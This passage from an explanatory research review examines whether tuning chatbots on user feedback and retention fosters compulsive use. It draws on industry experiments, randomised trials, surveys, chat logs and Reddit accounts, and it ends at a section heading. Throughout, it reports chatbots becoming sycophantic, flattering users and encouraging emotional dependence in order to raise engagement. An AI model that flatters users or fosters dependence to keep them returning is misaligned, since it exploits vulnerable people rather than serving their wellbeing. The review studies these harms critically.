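Some companies now optimise for return visits more directly. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how Slingshot AI tuned Ash, its mental health support chatbot, for next-day retention. The company changed the system prompt, the written instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts, without retraining the model.

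In each cycle, a team of AI agents analysed thousands of recent conversations, looked for behaviours that correlated with whether users returned, and wrote revised prompts. After a clinical review, Slingshot tested up to three of these prompts on real users for about 48 hours. It rejected any that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one with the largest gain in next-day retention. If none did better, it kept the old prompt.

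Seven of eight cycles produced a new prompt. Multiplying their measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention, but this overstates the effect because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky. After correcting for this, the researchers put the total gain at 13.2%. Only two cycles gave a clear result on their own, so a company can make real progress on retention through a series of small changes that would each be hard to distinguish from chance.

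Zhu and colleagues give several reasons for judging a mental health service by whether people come back the next day. The app records retention automatically, whereas many people don't complete clinical questionnaires. Ash users who engage more also show greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. And enough people have to return before anyone can measure longer-term benefits.

These are reasonable arguments for measuring retention, but weaker ones for optimising it. People who are getting better may keep using Ash because it is helping them, in which case pushing others to use it more wouldn't necessarily help. Retention also falls when someone recovers and stops using the chatbot, and stays high if users can't get through a day without it. The sycophancy check is a safeguard, but users can still come to depend on a chatbot that doesn't flatter them.

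Meta has tried predicting even quicker returns. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user of a general assistant would start another session within six hours. Meta uses the prediction to help choose which partly trained models and system prompts to test live, but not as a training reward.

The researchers compared such predictions with the results of 27 live experiments, which measured engagement over seven days. In the last eight experiments, 68 of 113 comparisons showed a clear change in engagement. The return model on its own predicted a change 72 times. It was right 24 times and predicted the wrong direction 31 times. The researchers then combined it with a few other facts, including whether one version came from a more capable class of model. The combined score made 75 predictions; 58 were right and none was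 in the wrong direction.

All 31 backwards predictions involved models of different capability. One possible reason is that a poor answer can bring someone back to try again. Li and colleagues warn that a return within six hours doesn't reveal whether the assistant was useful. The return model could also be at fault, because it had to score replies from versions unlike those in its training data. Either way, predictions that people would return soon were a poor guide to whether they would use the product more over a week.

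The paper states that "Engagement is not user welfare" and warns that tuning for engagement can reward needlessly long interactions. It recommends basing launch decisions on randomised experiments and human review. But the experiments measure engagement too, so any concern for users' welfare has to come from the human review.

### Do long chats bring people back?

Data from an older Microsoft chatbot suggest that people who have longer conversations may visit less often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examines the complete chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, which had the persona of a 21-year-old woman and ran from 2016 to 2019. The tenth of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if this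 means losing people sooner, and they acknowledge that they can't answer the question from their data.

Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Someone who visits once and talks for three hours has a very high average session length, while someone who visits fifty times will almost certainly have some short sessions that lower the average. A list of the longest averages will therefore include many people who rarely visited. Zo also had almost no memory, which put off people who had confided in it and found the next day that it had forgotten everything. A companion that remembers its users wouldn't have this problem.

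The pattern also looks different when the logs are split by what people wanted from Zo. These averages leave out people who tried it only briefly:

| Main motive | Share of users | Sessions | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and other set features | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| General conversation | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| A virtual girlfriend | 2.1% | 10.2 | 40.4 |

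Zo users who wanted a friend or girlfriend talked for longer and came back more often. These data therefore give little reason to expect that long conversations drive companion users away.

The experiments, which are better evidence than logs, also show that the two can rise together. Chai's reward model for continued conversation increased both, though it wasn't the best way to increase retention. Meta's character team measured "breadth", which reflects how many days a week people used the characters, and "depth", which is how much active users used them. One version raised depth by 19.4% and breadth by only 2.1%. The next raised depth by 11.2% and breadth by 8.8%. A company could easily choose a different chatbot depending on which of these numbers it looked at.

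### Why use rose, and whose

The link from tuning to behaviour is clearest for hearts, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts and could then count the goodbyes. The tests at Chai, Slingshot and Meta's character team also show that changing a chatbot can change how much people use it, but they provide much less evidence about which behaviours were responsible.

Nie and colleagues tested eight publicly released versions of Meta's characters, each against the version before it. Six improved on both breadth and depth, and for four of those both gains were statistically clear. But the new versions differed from the old ones in many ways. Over the course of the project, the team reduced needless refusals, fixed a tendency to answer Hindi speakers in English, and added image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in one test. People may use a chatbot more because it answers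 in their language, which wouldn't suggest compulsive use.

A narrower test gives better evidence that the tuning itself matters. The team trained two copies of one model, one using prompts from recent conversations and the other using prompts from conversations with older versions. The copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% greater depth. The reward still came mainly from hired annotators' preferences, so the result shows the value of recent conversations more than the effect of users' own ratings.

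Tuning harder doesn't always increase use. For the version released in November 2024, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth didn't change. The team concluded that it had overfitted, meaning that the chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that didn't engage real users more. The team now tries to keep that figure below 65%. This limits how hard the company tunes, but the limit is meant to protect engagement and wouldn't stop a harmful strategy that kept increasing it.

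Averages also make compulsive use harder to detect, because the same increase can come from everyone or from a single person. Suppose that 100 people each send 100 messages a week, and a new version raises the average by 20%. Everyone might now send 120, or 99 people might still send 100 while one sends 2,100, which is 300 a day. Looking at the heaviest users separately would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show whether the person sending 300 messages a day wanted to stop.

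None of these tests measured compulsive use or wellbeing. The companies counted messages, reactions and return visits, but didn't record whether people had lost sleep, tried to cut down or felt distressed without the chatbot. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence on whether changes in use led to compulsive use. Chai followed its groups of new users for thirty days, and could have asked a sample of those who stayed whether they wished they used the app less.

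## Randomised trials with people

Several academic groups have run randomised trials that asked people what Chai didn't, about their loneliness, attachment and wellbeing. But these trials usually told participants how often to chat and paid them for it, so the results show little about how much people would use the chatbot if left alone. None of the trials below compared a chatbot tuned on user feedback with an untuned one. Several varied a behaviour that such tuning might produce, such as warmth or flattery, and looked at how people responded.

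### Turning warmth up and down

The most informative trial so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers used a steering vector to change how strongly a chatbot acts like a friend while leaving its other abilities alone.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add partway through. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sounded like a friend with one that kept its distance. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable. The model's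 numbers *A* at the chosen layer become

*A* + λ*v*

where *v* is the vector and λ sets how much of it to add. At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and talked about itself. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. At 0 it was simply Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta.

The researchers steered the chatbots instead of simply instructing them to be warm, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. They simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation. Chatbots following a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, while steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

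The vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from sycophancy, which the trial can't separate from the vector's other effects.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five settings, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional and personal lives and half to debate UK policy, and they randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten participants finished. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions. People weren't randomly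 divided between the long study and the short one, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker than comparisons within them.

### Less engaging, harder to leave

This table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
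| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with warm chatbots |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with warm chatbots |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Adjusted for what people had said at the start |

People got used to the warm chatbots and found them slightly less engaging with each session, while they found the cold ones slightly more engaging. Yet the people with warm chatbots grew sadder about stopping and ended up keener on having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbots more while liking them less, the pattern that Berridge and Robinson described in addiction.

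The researchers call the sadness "separation distress", which may be too strong a term. They measured it with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were finished, and people can be sad that something has ended without craving more of it. Most of the rise also came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Still, the people with cold chatbots faced the same ending and were less sad about it, so warmth did make a difference.

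The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish straight away. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. But warm chatbots didn't get clearly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because the coldest one got a surprising number. Some people were probably just being polite.

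Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's trends in liking and sadness. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which they treat as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. The figure is one in 11 when people who discussed their emotional lives with a warm chatbot are compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

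The underlying rates are less alarming than those ratios. The paper's odds ratios imply that about 27% of people showed the pattern in the warm, emotional condition and roughly 18% in the cold, political one. If nearly a fifth of people show signs of dependency on a cold chatbot that debates policy with them, the pattern can't mean very much by itself. The main classification was also based only on the direction of change, so a tiny drift counted as much as a steep one.

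Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing into two scores, and found that a chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to either. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the emotional-topics group missed out on an improvement rather than being harmed, but this comparison is weaker evidence because it wasn't randomised.

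### Why early ratings mislead

In this trial, participants' ratings put the warm chatbots 11 points ahead on engagement in first conversations, but only 4 points ahead by the twentieth session. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings from first conversations would therefore have overestimated how much regular users value warmth by a factor of nearly three. Hired annotators probably have the same bias, because they judge replies without any history with the chatbot.

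People still preferred the warm chatbots after four weeks, however, so the early ratings exaggerated that preference but were right about its direction. If both trends had continued linearly, the cold chatbots would have caught up a little over two weeks later. But the trends could equally have levelled off, and the trial was too short to show which would happen.

Meta collects feedback from people who have used its characters for months as well as from beginners, and the long-term users' ratings would already reflect some of the boredom. A company could also avoid the problem by optimising for return visits, but that might make things worse. The warm chatbots lost much of their appeal while increasing people's wish for AI companionship, and if that wish brings people back, optimising for return visits will favour chatbots that increase it.

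Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, while maximum warmth put people off. This suggests that users may not reject a chatbot before it becomes risky, because the version they liked best was also the one they became most attached to. A company that tuned on approval would move towards that setting, whether or not it had considered attachment.

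To measure how relationship-seeking real products were, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of λ = 0.28, more than halfway from plain Llama to the peak. Written instructions to be friendly could have caused this trend, as could tuning on people's preferences, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

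### Flattery without the rest

A trial of sycophancy alone partly addresses one of the gaps in Kirk's design. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. Over three weeks, participants had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas where agreeing too readily could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

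People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they didn't spend less time with other people. A statistical analysis linked this lower satisfaction to people feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends.

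These effects are small, and the study fixed the number of conversations, so it couldn't test whether flattery makes people talk to a chatbot more. In a separate experiment that came closer to testing this, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is direct evidence that people's choices reward sycophancy, which the theory of feedback tuning depends on. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, so the evidence has the same weakness as any other early rating.

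### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomised whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an expressive one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic the person liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, so this is one of the few trials to measure something close to compulsive use.

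None of the assigned conditions significantly affected those outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results, whichever condition they were in.

That second finding doesn't show that heavy use does harm, because participants chose how long to chat beyond a five-minute minimum, so the amount of use wasn't random. For example, 90 participants might have an ordinary month, chat for six minutes a day and score 2 for loneliness, while the other ten go through a break-up, chat for twenty minutes a day and score 3. The heavy users would then be lonelier by a full point even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Measuring loneliness at the start doesn't solve this, because the break-up might happen in the second week. Dependence could also come first and cause the heavy use.

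To test the effect of time spent chatting, researchers would need to randomise it, for instance by limiting some people to five minutes a day and setting no limit for others. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as De Freitas (2026) points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, so it can't show whether a month of ChatGPT was better or worse than a month without it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports the same experiment alongside an analysis of conversations on OpenAI's platform.

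*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later result from the same trial. Over the month, participants' preferences for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had asked for a human but been given the AI also shifted towards choosing an AI, although they found the AI no more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants had found a human.

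This could be the start of a self-reinforcing habit, but a more ordinary explanation is that those people had expected little emotional support from an AI, got more, and updated their view. Kirk's participants may likewise have wanted more AI companionship because they had discovered that they liked it. Any effect of five minutes' use may also be short-lived. In Kirk's single-session group, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how much participants wanted companionship a month later.

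### Trials with null or favourable results

If companion apps were strongly habit-forming for most people, a trial of one might show it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships.

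People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships. However, the researchers didn't randomise how humanlike it seemed, and their measure of impact counted both help and harm, so this doesn't show that Replika damaged anyone's relationships.

Guingrich and Graziano then checked whether people kept using Replika or playing the games after the study ended, when they were no longer paid to. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. According to De Freitas, the games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks later.

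This is some of the best evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook people in general, because it concerns voluntary use. But popular word games are a demanding comparison, and few people struggle to give up a daily puzzle. The participants had also joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion. With fewer than 200 people, the trial could easily have missed a problem that affects one user in a hundred.

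Other trials have tested whether chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up. In a six-week trial with students, a companion designed for wellbeing reduced loneliness compared with no intervention. De Freitas is a co-author of both studies, so independent replications would be useful.

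The University of British Columbia's announcement *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an independent trial with less encouraging results. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Texting a fellow student may also have worked because it offered a potential friend.

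The two sets of results are compatible if chatbots relieve loneliness for an evening without making people less lonely in general. That wouldn't settle whether they cause dependence, since temporary relief can come from something addictive, like a cigarette, or something that isn't, like a hot bath. Someone who feels better after each conversation but no better by the end of the month has a reason to keep coming back, but these trials didn't follow people to see whether they could stop.

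### Giving up AI for two weeks

Another approach is to take chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

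Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

The trial tested general assistants, which participants used mostly as tools; 84% of them used ChatGPT primarily for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result may reflect people asking a chatbot practical questions instead of family or friends more than it reflects companionship. Giving up a companion chatbot could reduce loneliness more, if people return to their friends, or increase it, if they have few friends to return to.

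Two weeks after the study, both groups reported less problematic use than at the start. The two-week group had the larger drop, but the difference could be due to chance. That group also reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but the usage data some participants shared didn't show a clear difference.

The trial gives only limited evidence on whether regular users can stop using AI. Of the two-week group members who finished the trial, 81% avoided AI throughout, but they received $80 for doing so, and the trial admitted only people who had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who couldn't face two weeks without it would have turned the offer down, so the trial probably left out many of the people who matter most to the question of compulsive use.

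Another problem is that 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this, but an effect as small as 0.10 could still depend on who left.

### What a small average can hide

In most of these trials, the average effects were small or indistinguishable from zero. That is good evidence that a few weeks with a chatbot doesn't seriously harm the typical volunteer, but it is much weaker evidence about rare, severe harm.

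Kirk and colleagues estimated that warmth had an average effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. An average this close to zero could still hide serious harm to a small share of users. If warm chatbots had left 98% of people unaffected and made the other 2% worse by two standard deviations, which for many of them would mean going from ordinary health to serious trouble, the average would have fallen by 0.04, which is within the interval. Among a million users, that 2% would be 20,000 people.

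By the same arithmetic, the chatbot could have helped a few people enormously without changing the average much. The example shows only that this trial couldn't have ruled out severe harm, not that such harm is likely.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery affects some kinds of people more than others. They found no greater effect on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI advice. This counts against the simple view that flattery affects only isolated people. But such comparisons cover only the traits that researchers chose to measure, and a trial of volunteers may include very few people in crisis.

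Counting severe cases is a better method than comparing average wellbeing. If tuning raised the share of users who lose control of their use from 1% to 2%, and each additional case lowered that person's wellbeing by two standard deviations, average wellbeing would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, but only about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting the rise in cases. If the rise were from 0.1% to 0.2%, counting cases would require about 23,500 people in each group, which is more than most universities can manage but ordinary for a company.

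### The missing trial

To find out whether tuning on user feedback leads to compulsive use, researchers would have to randomise the tuning itself. They could train several copies of one chatbot, as Han and colleagues did for hearts. One copy would be trained without user feedback, another on explicit feedback such as hearts, and a third on implicit feedback such as return visits. All the copies would need the same memory, speed, price and notifications.

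Participants should then use the chatbot as much or as little as they like for at least six months. This is the biggest difference from the existing trials, and it matters because researchers can't observe compulsive use if they set the number of minutes.

The main outcome would be loss of control. Interviewers who didn't know which version each person had could ask about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, missed work and use that continued despite these problems. Researchers could also ask everyone each Sunday how much they wanted to use the chatbot in the coming week, then compare the answers with usage logs, much as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. They could also offer people money to stop for a few days and record how many refused or started again early. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who were willing to stop, whereas this trial would measure that willingness.

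Such a trial could test all three links at once, using the chatbot's replies, the logs and the interviews. Comparing the tuned and untuned groups might give any of these results:

| Time spent with the tuned chatbot | Loss of control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Tuning makes some people's use compulsive |
| Higher | Same | People use it more because they want to |
| Same | Higher | Some people become stuck while others use it less |
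| Same | Same | This tuning is probably harmless, if the trial was large enough |

If loss of control increased, researchers would need another trial to find out why, perhaps with a version tuned the same way but steered to be less warm or less flattering.

The main practical difficulty is that people given a duller chatbot may leave for a competitor, and researchers would have to keep tracking them after they left. If the researchers surveyed only people still using the chatbot after six months, the tuned group might look worse only because it had kept some struggling users whom the other version had lost.

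It would also be ethically hard to justify giving people a chatbot suspected of causing compulsive use. But companies already give tuned chatbots to millions of people. A trial could leave that product as it is and randomly give some new users a version without the tuning, so that nobody faces a greater risk than they would have anyway. New users would be better for this than existing ones, because De Freitas describes people grieving when an update changes a companion they are attached to, and that distress would be hard to tell apart from the effects of the tuning.

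A company could do most of this with systems it already has. Meta, for example, would only have needed to keep the three versions from its hearts test running for months and survey the users.

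## Surveys, chat logs and users' own accounts

Nobody has published a trial like that, so most of the direct evidence on compulsive use comes from people who were already using chatbots, through surveys, donated chat logs and Reddit posts about trying to stop. This evidence leaves little doubt that some users have lost control of their use, but gives only a rough idea of how many. It also reveals little about tuning, because users don't know how a company trained its chatbot and researchers usually don't either.

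### More than a thousand Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats, totaling 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Asking people for their main purpose therefore misses a lot of companion use.

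People who used chatbots more intensively, meaning as a bigger part of their daily lives, reported higher wellbeing on the whole. Those who used them mainly for companionship reported wellbeing about half a standard deviation lower than other users. This gap was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. Heavy use can therefore accompany higher or lower wellbeing, depending on what people use the chatbot for.

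None of this shows that companionship made anyone unhappy. Suppose a woman moves to a new city for work, knows nobody there, and starts talking to a character every evening. A survey in her second month will record a companion user with few friends and low wellbeing, but the chatbot caused neither. Her unhappiness led her to the chatbot, which is reverse causation. Her colleagues who grew up in the city have friends to see, so they use the app only for games, if at all. Comparing her with them is comparing a newcomer with people who are already settled, which is the problem of self-selection.

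Zhang and colleagues found signs of self-selection, since people with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. But network size and five other characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in who chose companionship.

The survey measured life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging. It had no question about whether people had tried to cut down and failed, so even a perfect causal estimate from these data would be about unhappiness, not compulsive use.

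### The same users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about 12 months later. Surveying people twice makes it possible to account for their starting wellbeing.

How people used chatbots at the start had no clear direct link to their wellbeing a year later, but there was an indirect link through time spent with other people. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a drop in wellbeing of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but tiny.

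Even this small link may not be causal, because the second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing at the same time. If the woman in the example had moved house between the two surveys, she would have reported more chatbot use, less company and lower wellbeing in the second. Adjusting for how she felt a year earlier wouldn't correct for this, because she was fine then.

Folk and Dunn (2026) also studied companionship over time. Zhang and colleagues count that study among those linking AI companions to problems such as greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less offline social contact.

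The follow-up gives some evidence on whether people can leave. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. The odds of still using it roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how intensively people had used chatbots. But those who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely to quit as everyone else. If companionship were generally hard to give up, fewer of them would probably have left.

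That is mildly reassuring, but 63% of the original group did not answer the second survey. Some had probably lost interest in chatbots, and others may have been struggling too much to respond. The people who carried on may also simply have liked the app.

### How many people are attached to ChatGPT?

Companies can look for signs of dependence in far more conversations than any university can. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to find cues such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support. They also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

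Even in this group, most people rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. Each cue appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users for that cue, and for a few people the cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months of tracking, emotional content mostly declined or stayed level, but it rose for a small minority. The researchers couldn't determine whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in these people's lives had caused the rise.

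In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that, across its whole user base, 0.15% of users in a given week "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" (quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*). The Star (2025) describes this category as people relying on the chatbot instead of real-world support, and reports that it appeared in 0.03% of messages.

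ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Dataconomy, 2025), so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. By 3 December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* on the Chinese news site DoNews. If the share is the same, that is now about 1.8 million people a week, but it may well have changed because OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then.

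Small errors could also distort the estimate. If the company's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The method would miss people who are attached but never show it in what they type.

We also can't work out from a weekly figure how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over a year would be 0.15% if the same people show signs of attachment every week, but nearly 8% if they are different people each week.

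Most people use ChatGPT for work or information, so the share flagged for signs of heightened attachment must be higher among companion users. Pew's surveys suggest that about 8% of American chatbot users use them for companionship. If that were true of ChatGPT's users worldwide, and everyone flagged was in that group, about 2% of companion users would show these signs in a given week.

However, attachment and compulsive use can each occur without the other, so the number of compulsive users could be well below or well above 1.8 million.

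### Romance and longer conversations

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them members of a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers had a language model label each message, for example as expressing romantic interest, and then counted how many messages followed it in the conversation. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, accounting for how far into the conversation the message came.

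Romance may well keep people talking, but the same pattern would appear if romance merely takes time to develop. If nobody said anything romantic in the first 50 messages, for example, all the romantic messages would be in long conversations. The median conversation in these logs was 14 messages long, which leaves 7 messages at the halfway point, whereas a conversation of 200 messages has 100 left. Romantic messages would therefore be followed by many more messages, even if they didn't prolong any conversation. Adjusting for relative position in the conversation doesn't solve this, because both of these examples are at the halfway point.

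The user's plans could also explain the difference. Someone who opens the app for romantic conversation has probably set aside more time than someone who wants help with an email. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic topics could "promote or result from" excessive use.

When a user in the logs expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within its next three messages. Language models tend to continue a conversation in the user's tone, so this doesn't show that tuning on feedback was responsible. The study also had no comparison group of people who flirted with a chatbot and came to no harm, so we can't tell from it how risky flirting is.

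### What people say when they can't stop

The clearest descriptions of compulsive use come from people who think they have a problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of these, 197 mentioned specific symptoms:

| Symptom | What it means | Share of the 197 |
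|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Chatting dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | 55% |
| Conflict | It gets in the way of work, school or other activities | 32% |
| Trouble managing emotions | The person finds feelings hard to control | 24% |
| Relapse | The person can't cut down by choice | 23% |
| Withdrawal | Stopping brings on negative emotions | 19% |
| Mood change | The person chats for a thrill or to change how they feel | 14% |

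One person kept trying to return to old hobbies but ended up opening the app, and reinstalled it every time they deleted it. Doing anything else now made their chest hurt, and only chatting relieved the stress. Another had cried over how much time they spent on something imaginary, yet went back because it felt good, and ended up lonely again. Two people dreamed of using a chatbot while they were trying to quit, and one woke up believing the relapse was real.

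These accounts match the definition of compulsive use much better than anything measured in the trials. They can't show how common compulsive use is, because the researchers searched for words like "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and kept only posts by people who said they had the problem. The percentages also don't show how common each symptom is among people with the problem, since people don't list every symptom in a Reddit post.

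Shen and colleagues attribute the appeal mainly to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, their term for people getting exactly what they want with very little effort. They classed 125 cases as escapist role-play, 86 as attachment to a companion, and 13 as endless pursuit of information. Users cited the freedom to customise characters and stories in 22 of the role-play cases, and the chatbot's agreeableness in 13 of the attachment cases.

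Training on feedback could make a chatbot more agreeable, but people could invent characters and start new stories endlessly even if the company had never collected feedback, so some compulsive use would probably exist without feedback tuning. However, users can't see the training, and a reply may seem to be exactly what they wanted because a reward model selected it.

Teenagers describe similar problems. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software judged likely to be by people aged 13 to 17. These users describe emotional dependence, companions replacing friends, and disruption to school and social life. Outages and changes to the service also distressed some of them. Users felt guilty towards the companion or grieved for it even when they knew it was artificial.

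Nobody verified the users' ages, and the software that selected the quotations had instructions to prioritise dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. The size of the collection therefore cannot be used to estimate how many teenagers have these problems. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews other research that also describes users who relapse after trying to stop, or whose schoolwork and sleep suffer.

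### When a companion disappears

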